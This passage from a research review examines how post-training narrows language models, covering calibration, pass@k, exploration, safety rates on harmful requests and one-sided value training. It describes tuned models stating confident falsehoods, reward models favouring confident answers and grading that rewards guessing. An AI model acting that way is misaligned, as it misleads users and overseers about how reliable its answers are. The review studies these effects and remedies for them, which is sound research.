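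The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The main results show accuracy falling after tuning, by about 10 points for Mistral 7B, while the breakdown by question set shows it rising. The tuned Qwen3 8B has 1,768 confident errors in one table and 924 in two others, but every version of the figures shows a large increase in confident errors.

The chat template explains some of the increase in confident errors. When Huang and colleagues removed the template from three tuned models, confident errors fell from 1,630 to 864 for Mistral 7B, from 924 to 378 for Qwen3 8B and from 637 to 108 for Llama 3 8B. The paper attributes most of the increase to changes in the weights, but by these counts removing the template eliminated between half and 85% of it. Without the template, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

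The template mattered less on multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. When they measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, ECE averaged 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the tuned models without the template and 0.22 with it. When they asked the models to state a percentage for each option, ECE averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in their usual chat format. Someone who relies on stated percentages would therefore gain little by going back to a base model.

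These comparisons cover post-training as a whole. To separate the stages, Huang and colleagues tested the Tülu 3 checkpoints, whose answers stayed about three tokens long. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after SFT, 621 after DPO and 852 after RLVR, so DPO accounts for 46% of the total increase. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo 2 7B on trivia questions and measured an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after RLVR. Nakkiran and colleagues found that the base and SFT versions of a Mistral model were better calibrated than the DPO version. Preference fine-tuning made calibration worse in all three families, but SFT and RLVR contributed too.

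### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed each model a question and an answer, then asked how likely the answer was to be right. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn.

Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the difference ranged from 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite pattern.

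Putting the answer in the user's turn is therefore an easy way to get a more cautious estimate. But the MMLU test somewhat exaggerates the benefit. The researchers asked about all four options for each question, three of which are always wrong, so anything that lowered confidence across the board would have improved the score. The effect also appeared on school math problems and open-ended questions, though it was usually smaller.

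### Why tuning makes models overconfident

Training a model to predict text encourages calibration. Suppose a base model gives its top answer a 70% probability on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could predict its training text better by moving some probability from the top answers to the others, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model trained for long enough will usually learn such an easy adjustment. But it can do so only if it can estimate how likely each answer is before it starts writing. This may be why even base models were poorly calibrated when they reasoned step by step, since the answer then depends on reasoning they have not yet written.

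Preference fine-tuning has no such pressure. Suppose that the reference model gives its top answer a probability of 70%, that this answer is right 70% of the time, and that its reward is 0.1 higher than the alternatives' whether or not it is correct. At β = 0.05, the formula for the optimum multiplies the answer's odds by $e^2$, which raises its probability to about 95%. The answer is still right only 70% of the time, so training has produced the 25-point error in the opening example.

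Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that the reward models used in RLHF often score confident answers higher whether or not they are correct, so a model trained on those scores learns to sound confident.

DPO can add to the problem if it runs for too long. When each pair of answers has a single recorded judgment, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the chosen and rejected answers widens, so training keeps widening it. Huang and colleagues trained a Mistral model with DPO for ten passes through the data. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first pass to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. Capping the gap preserved accuracy and reduced confident errors by 35% at the eighth pass, but by only 2% after the first, so the cap is mostly useful for unusually long training.

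Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost three points and a right one earned one, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right. RLVR with rewards of 1 and 0 creates the same incentive during training. A model could guess and still state a low confidence, but this kind of grading gives no credit for that.

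### Repairs that leave the model unchanged

If the base model is available, it can provide confidence estimates for the tuned model's answers. Tan and colleagues had the tuned model write an answer, then ran the same text through its base model and averaged the probabilities it gave each token. On trivia questions, ECE fell from 0.17 to 0.03 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.34 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.21 to 0.03 for Olmo 2 7B. The user still gets the tuned model's answer, so answer quality does not drop.

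The method worked less well on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where ECE fell from 0.44–0.56 to 0.23–0.32. Fitting a temperature to questions with known answers gave a lower ECE there (0.05–0.13), but the fitted temperature transferred poorly to other question sets, where ECE averaged 0.09 higher than on the set used for fitting.

Tan and colleagues also found a way to avoid running a second model. They trained a linear map from the tuned model's last internal state to the base model's, and used the result to estimate the base model's probabilities. This worked nearly as well, with an average ECE of 0.19 compared with 0.16. Tuning therefore seems to leave much of the information about uncertainty inside the model, even though its output probabilities no longer reflect it.

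Users without access to the weights can rephrase a question and compare the answers. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, drew 12 answers to each trivia question from Llama 2 and used the variation among them to predict errors. When they asked every question in one wording, the AUROC was 0.88 for the base model and 0.79 for the chat model. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases raised the chat model's AUROC to 0.84 and barely changed the base model's. Raising the sampling temperature also improved the scores in a test on GPT-3.5 but made the answers less accurate.

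### Repairs that retrain the model

SFT can restore calibration if it trains the model to recognize when it is wrong. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with Qwen3 4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it on seven benchmark tasks and on judging whether its own answers were correct. ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.88, and accuracy rose from 78% to 82%. For math and trivia, they used the model's own correct answers as examples. When they used the math data's original solutions instead, accuracy on those problems fell from 92% to 83%.

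In Xie and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning and DPO lowered ECE to 0.135 and 0.117, respectively, although the researchers say both methods made confidence less reliable. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy without making confidence more informative. AUROC stayed at 0.81 after reinforcement learning and fell to 0.79 after DPO. The SFT result is less general than it looks because the researchers trained and tested the model on the same kinds of tasks. They did not measure output diversity, which more SFT could reduce.

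Another approach rewards honest confidence during reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model states a confidence after its answer, and the reward includes a penalty equal to the squared error. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected penalty for stating $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Developers must also keep the reward for correct answers. Otherwise a model could give wrong answers at 0% confidence and lose nothing.

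In CALIBER, the model outputs a confidence estimate before and after its reasoning. Training compares the first estimate with how often the model solves the problem across attempts, and the second with whether this answer is right. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems with each method, starting from the same checkpoint.

| | ECE, math | AUROC, math | Accuracy, math | ECE, trivia |
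|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.208 | 0.64 | 76.1% | 0.276 |
| RLVR | 0.211 | 0.50 | 78.9% | 0.317 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.75 | 78.6% | 0.161 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.81 | 78.0% | 0.082 |

RLVR alone made the model more accurate but left its stated confidence useless for spotting errors. The confidence rewards fixed this and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The trivia results are the fairer test, because Finlay and colleagues picked the best checkpoint for each method using the same math problems on which they report results. Calibration remained poor on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions of which the model got only 5% right. ECE there was 0.30 with CALIBER, compared with 0.79 for RLVR. All these rewards came from checked answers, so the results don't show how well the method would work with preference scores.

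### Calibration, variety and exploration

A model's calibration can be independent of how varied its answers are, because the confidence it states in an answer need not depend on how often it gives that answer. When confidence is measured by agreement among samples, however, mode collapse directly causes overconfidence. If all the samples match, agreement is 100%, so the model is calibrated only if it is always right. Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and in 68% of cases the same wrong answer recurred. Using the spread of sampled answers to detect errors gave an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for tuned ones, which is little better than chance. Low agreement can also make a model look unsure when a question has many right answers. For example, a model asked for any African capital might correctly name a different one each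 time.

Calibration matters for exploration because a learner that misjudges its uncertainty can't identify which options it needs to explore. In directed exploration, the learner tries the options it is most uncertain about, so a model that assigns 95% confidence to a bad guess has no reason to check it. Miscalibration also affects active learning, where developers use a model's confidence to choose its next training examples. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a miscalibrated model will lead developers to choose the wrong examples.

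Xie and colleagues tested a simple form of this by letting Qwen3 4B look up documents whenever its confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased lookups only from 25% to 31% of questions, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After the calibrating SFT, the same change increased lookups from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 70%, the model looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from doing so for all of them.

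The original model was almost as good as the SFT version at choosing which questions to look up first. When each version looked up about a fifth of the questions, accuracy rose by 7.9 points for the original and 8.3 points after SFT. The main advantage of calibration in this test was control over how much to explore. No threshold in that range could make the original model look up more than about a third of the questions, although further lookups would have raised its accuracy by another 7 points.

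## What narrowing costs in solving problems

A narrow model tends to repeat the approach it favors. This makes it more reliable on problems that approach can solve, but extra tries rarely help on the rest. Whether narrowing is useful overall depends on how many tries the user can run and whether there is a way to check the answers. Most of the evidence comes from RLVR rather than preference fine-tuning.

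### Counting successes over many tries

If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark score is the average over its problems. Nobody knows $p$ exactly. Evaluators therefore draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible groups of $k$ answers would include a correct one:

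$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose 2 of 10 answers are correct and $k$ is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 78%. Putting $p$ = 0.2 into the first formula gives 67%, and that shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

The next table compares two imaginary models. On each try, the base model solves any given problem with probability 0.1. The tuned model solves 60% of the problems with probability 0.9 per try and never solves the rest.

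| Tries | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | 19% | 59% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 64 | over 99% | 60% |

The base model overtakes the tuned model at nine tries. The tuned model is better for someone who reads one answer, and the base model is better for someone who can run 64 tries and check them automatically. Without a checker, the base model's lead is hard to use because nobody knows which of the 64 answers is right. Majority voting can sometimes identify the right answer, as it did for the Olmo 3 base model.

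### Crossings after RLVR

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR on math, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on the first try, but the starting models overtook them after tens or hundreds of tries. On the Minerva math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems at 128 tries than its trained version. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

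They also tracked one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model through training. These are its scores on competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, before most of the loss. The crossing isn't inevitable, since three of the six algorithms compared left pass@256 on these problems equal to the base model's or slightly higher.

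Two obvious remedies failed. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's did not close the gap. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR raises the probability of solutions the base model could already find and adds no new ones. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a small Qwen model. The model got 29 school math problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but when given up to 64 tries, the untrained model solved all 29. Yue and colleagues' stronger claim, that the base model already contains every reasoning path the trained model uses, has less support. It rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers to just two problems.

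### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that base models catch up when given many tries partly because they reach correct answers through bad reasoning. They counted a correct answer only if another model also judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with RLVR led its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024.

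Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the reasoning for problems that a model solved in under 5% of its tries. The base model used valid reasoning at least once on 24 of the 25 such problems it solved in school math, and on 5 of 6 from AIME. Their check covers few problems, while Wen and colleagues' check depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge that could mark untidy reasoning as wrong. Programming provides better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing there, so guessing may exaggerate the loss in math but is unlikely to explain all of it.

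### Which problems a model loses

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports how many questions several models solved at least once in 1,024 tries.

| Questions | Model and RL training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | Qwen, math | 27 | 25 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | Qwen, math | 23 | 25 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | Gemma, math | 20 | 18 |
| CodeContests (377) | Qwen, math | 238 | 240 |
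| CodeContests (377) | Qwen, math and code | 238 | 228 |

The small totals net out larger losses and gains. In the last row, the model lost 22 questions and gained 12. Some of these changes are due to chance. Of the two AIME 2024 questions that the Qwen model lost, it had originally answered one correctly three times in 1,024 tries and the other only once. A model with a true success rate of 1 in 1,024 would get no correct answers in 37% of such tests, even without any training in between.

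*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to problems like these, which the base model rarely solves. Training samples few answers to each problem, so the model can settle on a wrong approach before the right one appears in any sample.

Some of the lost solutions may be easy to recover. In *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026), reinforcement learning lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model's pass@256 from 51.2% to 47.5%. Adding instructions to behave in different ways raised the score to 50.8% without further training. A 4-billion-parameter model showed no loss (63.3% before and 64.2% after), but the comparison favored the trained version because 22% of the model's answers ran past the length limit before training, compared with 1% afterwards.

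### How practice on one problem affects another

*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) compared RLVR training runs with the same number of samples from the untrained model. The models in training tried fewer different answers, even on problems they had never solved, and eventually solved fewer of the training problems. Standard RLVR makes no direct update from a problem when every sampled answer is wrong, but all problems share one set of weights, so a habit learned on one spreads to others.

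A higher average can come with such losses. Suppose approach A solves six of ten problems, approach B solves only the other four, and a model uses each half the time. It solves every problem with probability 50%. If training raises the use of A to 90%, the average rises to 58%, but success on the B problems falls to 10%. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, proves more generally that if every approach is the only way to solve some of the problems, any shift between approaches that raises pass@1 must lower success on some problem. The result doesn't hold if one approach works at least as well as the others on every problem, since the model can then switch to it without lowering success on any of them.

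Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the range of problems a model can solve. The proof doesn't establish this for real models, because it holds fixed both the list of approaches and how well each one works. A real model may get better at an approach or put together a new one.

### Stopping earlier and rewarding new answers

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the loss of diversity to continuing to train after the useful learning is over. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 math problems for 20 epochs. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

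They explain that the model samples eight answers for each problem, and one correct answer suggests a success rate of about 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is about $10^{-15}$, so further training on the problem can't noticeably improve its pass@256, but it still pushes the model toward the solutions it already produces most often. To test this, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong, so training could only make those wrong answers less likely. Pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

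Even ordinary training enabled the model to solve some problems it couldn't solve before, mostly early on, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Pass@256 can therefore fall even when the model has learned to solve some new problems. Bayesian Boundary Gating, a method based on these findings, concentrates training on problems the model rarely or never solves. The table shows results on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The second and third rows show results from a form of RLVR that reduces the weight on correct answers.

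| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| RLVR, 20 passes | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| RLVR, 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| Bayesian Boundary Gating | 37.1% | 78.5% |

Stopping after five passes instead of twenty lowered pass@1 by about two points and recovered most of the loss in pass@256. Developers can easily test this by saving checkpoints and measuring both scores. However, the experiments cover only one small training set, and twenty passes is a lot of repetition. Training on a larger and more varied set might cause a smaller loss.

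Song and colleagues' remedy is to reward the model for trying answers it has rarely given. They borrowed the idea from bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. If the model has already given answer $a$ to a problem $N$ times, the bonus is

$$b = \min\left(1, \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

This bonus helped the models solve more training problems but did not reliably help on new ones, perhaps because it rewarded them for returning to wrong answers. Subtracting a constant from the bonus worked better. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. This version and another that penalizes repeated answers within a batch beat ordinary training on nearly every measure up to 32 tries. The method relies on counting final answers, and the math problems had fewer than 50 each on average.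 It would be much harder to apply to essays or research plans.

### Reaching problems the starting model could not solve

ProRL, a 2025 method that continues reinforcement learning for much longer than usual, is the best-known counterexample to Yue and colleagues' claim. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), ProRL's new successes came from puzzles with letter shapes on a grid, on which the starting model did poorly.

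In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models, including a later version of ProRL, with the models they started from. These starting models had already learned to reason at length, so they were not base models in this report's sense. Yang sampled eight answers per problem and separated three sources of improvement: finishing within the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had finished and got wrong all eight times.

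When the ProRL model was tested on physics at the length limit used in its training, its whole gain came from finishing within that limit. Across all the models, newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets, after subtracting problems that only the starting model solved. Yang then checked 144 cases in which only the trained model had solved a physics problem, and confirmed only five. In most of the others, the starting model found the answer when given more tries. The number of training steps barely correlated (0.13) with reliably solving new problems, so longer training alone doesn't seem to be enough. Eight tries are too few to reveal losses that appear only after hundreds.

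The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from tasks where researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols under known rules. On the harder problems, the usual steps didn't fit within the length limit, so the model had to combine several steps into one. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 17.5% of 80 test problems within 1,024 tries and none at the two hardest levels. Afterward, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 tries.

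Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3 4B on simplifying logic circuits. Within 16 tries, the trained model solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the usual method, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024 tries. The trained model also used one shortcut correctly on 7 of 9 circuits, although training had never required it.

Part of this gain resembles what Yang calls finishing, because the length limit made the problems hard. But besides rambling less, the trained model combined steps in ways the starting model hardly ever did. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports an even larger change on a family of programming puzzles. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of them within 128 tries before staged reinforcement learning and all of them afterwards.

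Help from a stronger model can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with a teacher's guidance on problems near the limit of the model's ability, and raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of tries. This kind of training also produces large gains on *MATH-Beyond* (2025), a benchmark of problems that base models fail to solve in 1,024 tries. Imitating a teacher can therefore reduce the variety of a model's answers, as it did in Olmo 3, and still increase the number of problems the model can solve.

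### The little evidence on preference fine-tuning

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) provides a rare comparison of models before and after DPO, on logic problems that a program can check. At 4 billion parameters, the SFT and DPO versions both solved 7,213 problems at least once. The DPO version alone solved another 25, and the SFT version alone solved 8. These last two counts were 13 and 8 at 9 billion parameters, and 7 and 0 at 27 billion. DPO also made the models more likely to solve a problem on all four tries. It therefore improved reliability with almost no loss of solvable problems, though the comparison doesn't extend to hundreds of tries, where the losses from RLVR tend to appear.

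*Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured pass@k for DPO models at several temperatures on school math problems. For most values of $k$, standard DPO did best at a temperature of 0.5, half the setting used in training, so more randomness didn't lead to more solved problems. A modified DPO that controls entropy did better on these problems but made almost no difference on Python exercises at large $k$. Slocum and colleagues' soft preference learning also beat DPO on the hardest school problems. Both papers compare forms of DPO, so they give little evidence on whether DPO is better or worse than no preference training.

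Too much preference training can also reduce performance. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that performance on several tasks peaked at a certain amount of preference data and declined with more. This resembles the overtraining in RLVR, but the result concerns general performance and doesn't show that a loss of variety caused the decline.

None of these results shows whether narrowing like that in Olmo 3's correct algebra answers reduces the number of problems a model can solve in many tries. Comparing pass@k for checkpoints from before and after preference fine-tuning, up to the largest number of tries the product will use, would show this.

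### Adults and language models as scientists

Pass@k treats every try as independent, but a scientist chooses each experiment based on the last result. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of exploration with a machine that switches on when the right objects are placed on it. The learner can test any combination of four objects and decides when to stop, then must say which objects matter and whether the machine needs all of them together or any one of them. There are 32 possible explanations at the start, so about five ideally chosen tests would be enough.

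The researchers ran the task with 102 adults, who each saw one rule, and with six language models, which each did 24 trials per rule. The table shows how often they got both the objects and the rule right.

| | All objects needed | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
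| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

In Samiei and colleagues' study, GPT-5 did better than the average adult and was about as efficient, taking 10.4 tests in its successful trials on the harder rule, compared with 11.2 for adults. Samiei and colleagues emphasize that even strong models generally fell short of the top human participants on that rule, but they defined the top participants as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

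Another 204 adults took part without full control of the experiment. On the harder rule, people who ran their own tests identified the right objects 69% of the time, compared with 45% for people who only watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead, and only 12% of them succeeded. Proposing varied experiments is of little use to a learner who can't see the results, so a high diversity score on independent answers is weak evidence that a model will explore well.

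These results count against the idea that heavy post-training always ruins exploration, since GPT-5 was heavily post-trained and still explored well. They don't measure the effect of preference fine-tuning, because all six models were finished products and none was tested alongside its base version. The large differences between models could come from size, reasoning training or the amount of reasoning they did during the task. The shortfalls JafariRaviz and colleagues found in other interactive tasks are just as hard to attribute to one training stage.

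### The open problems solved in 2026

Heavily post-trained models solved famous open problems in mathematics in 2026, which is the strongest evidence against the worry about narrowing. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's article *Why would you ruin your career?* This shows that current post-training does not prevent models from finding solutions that people had not found. If a base model does limit what its trained version can do, as Yue and colleagues describe, the limit can still be high enough for major discoveries.

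But the success doesn't show that narrowing did no harm, because a large number of attempts can hide a large drop in each attempt's chance of success. Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. At least one will almost certainly succeed. If narrowing cuts each agent's chance to 1 in 10,000, the group still has a 63% chance. Real agents can also share results and work on different parts of a problem, so a team may be varied even if its underlying model is narrow. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well, since a computer can check finished proofs and discard the failures.

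The success also doesn't show which part of post-training helped. Training on checked answers may have supplied most of the skill, and preference fine-tuning may have helped, hurt or made no difference. Measuring the tradeoff would require giving a less-tuned version of the same model the same problem, tools and computing budget. If that version needed only 1,000 agents, narrowing would have multiplied the number of agents needed by about ten. If it needed 100,000, the extra tuning would have helped overall.

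## What narrowing costs and gains in alignment

A base model can produce many answers that users don't want from an assistant. Asked about a medicine, it might give sound advice, invent a dosage or repeat quack claims, because its training text contains examples of all three. Alignment training is supposed to make the bad answers rare. It can also make legitimate views rare, and sometimes hard to get even when a user asks for them.

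### Making harmful answers rare

Predicting text well is a different goal from being honest or safe. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) notes that a model trained only with text prediction and SFT may state falsehoods or behave harmfully even though it predicts its data well.

In problem solving, a wide range of answers helps because one good answer in many tries can be enough. Repeated tries also make a dangerous request more likely to succeed. If a model complies 1% of the time, someone who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of success. If it complies 0.01% of the time, the chance is 1%.

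*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Olmo 3 checkpoints gave real help with harmful requests. The requests came from two benchmarks, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged one answer to each. The last column adds the share of the base model's diversity that Karouzos and colleagues found at the same stages on ordinary tasks.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate | Diversity kept |
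|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% | 100% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% | 38% |
| Think, finished | 7.6% | 15.3% | 38% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% | 62% |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9% | 9.8% | 34% |

Post-training cut unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench by a factor of five to ten. The true improvement may be larger, because the judge counted any answer that didn't really help as safe, including rambling. The post-trained models were also much more reliable on school math problems, although tuned models tend to be overconfident.

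These figures support post-training more strongly than they support narrowing in general. The safest checkpoint, Instruct after SFT, was also the most varied of the four tuned ones. DPO then reduced its variety and raised its rate of unsafe answers. A model can evidently refuse harmful requests consistently and still give varied answers to ordinary ones. The DPO result does not show that preference fine-tuning is bad for safety, since preference pairs chosen to teach refusal might have lowered the rate of unsafe answers.

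Skipping SFT and DPO to keep the base model's variety was risky. The RL-Zero models, which went straight to RLVR, gave unsafe answers to between 10% and 56% of SORRY-Bench requests, depending on their training data. The least safe of them gave more unsafe answers than the base model, perhaps because it had learned to answer requests without learning to refuse any.

### Training models toward one side of a disagreement

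Dierking and colleagues studied what happens to legitimate views when training favors one side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural-value dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism and acceptance of hierarchy. The researchers trained twelve copies of a model, each to choose one side of one dimension. They held back every question about work and family, and a third of the rest, for testing.

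They measured three things:

- **Default:** how often the model chooses the trained side when the prompt doesn't mention a perspective.
- **Steerability:** how often it follows instructions to answer from each side. A question counts only if the model follows both instructions, so a model that always picks the same side scores zero.
- **Recognition:** how often it can tell which answer expresses a stated view, again for both sides.

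The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1. In the last column, the researchers had trained the one-sided models further, only on recognition questions.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

The one-sided default and the loss of steerability were just as strong on work and family questions, so the models had learned a general leaning, not just answers to particular questions. Steerability dropped quickly, to 27% after 48 updates, about a tenth of one pass through the data. GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 showed the same pattern under SFT.

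RLHF on Llama 3.1 had similar effects. As the KL penalty weakened, the trained side's share of default answers rose from 52% at β = 0.2 to 69% at 0.05 and 90% at 0.02 (in Lambert's notation, a larger β means a stronger penalty). When the researchers divided the preferences by reversing the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions, the trained side's share still reached 93% at the weakest penalty, about the same as with no reversals. The reward model had learned the majority's preference and applied it to nearly every question, which adds to the majority amplification that Slocum and colleagues describe.

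With DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, the default became almost completely one-sided at every penalty setting. Steerability, the model's ability to take the other side, stayed above 80% with a strong penalty (β = 2) but fell below 25% at β = 0.05, which is in the usual range.

### Do the models lose the other view?

A model that fails to take a requested side may not recognize which answer fits that side, or it may recognize the answer and still not give it. Dierking and colleagues found that recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. Only a small share of the failures looked like refusal. The success of recognition training also suggests that recognition and steering are linked, but the prompts for the two are worded so similarly that the researchers can't rule out simple transfer between them.

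The models probably still had some understanding of the opposing view. The recognition test required a model to pick one of two answers, and training had rewarded it for always picking the same side in that format, so it could fail simply by repeating the trained choice. When the final Llama models had to argue for the opposing side in their own words, they still leaned toward it, scoring 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, down from about 6.3 before training. Steerability had declined, but by much less than the multiple-choice result of 0.9% suggests.

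A second experiment makes recognition look less central. The researchers took 719 political questions from Pew surveys and trained Llama toward the majority position of either very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't explain the decline. Training on recognition still raised steerability to 66%, while the default stayed at 90%.

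Recognition training also had drawbacks. One of the twelve CDEval models lost its trained default and chose the trained side only 35% of the time. Another gave usable written answers only 21% of the time.

The experiments show that one-sided training can damage steerability, but they don't show how much damage ordinary training does. Developers don't normally train a model to take one side of every question about a value, and their data usually rewards following instructions too. Dierking and colleagues ran each setting once, so some differences between settings may be chance. The multiple-choice scores compare the probabilities of two answer letters, which together held less than 40% of the probability in most of the RLHF models. Sorensen and colleagues found that released models often adapt to a prompt less well than their base models do, which suggests that the problem exists outside these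 experiments, though probably in a milder form.

### Choosing the mix of views

Recognition training helps users who ask for another view but leaves the default one-sided for everyone else. Dierking and colleagues' other remedy changes the default. The developer chooses a target distribution $q$, which states how often each perspective should appear, and training penalizes the model for departing from it:

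$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The first two terms are the ordinary RLHF objective. In the third, $p_\pi$ is the share of the model's answers that express each perspective, and λ sets the strength of the new penalty. The optimal mix lies between the RLHF mix and the target:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_{\text{RLHF}}(s)^{1-a}\, q(s)^{a}, \qquad a = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \beta}$$

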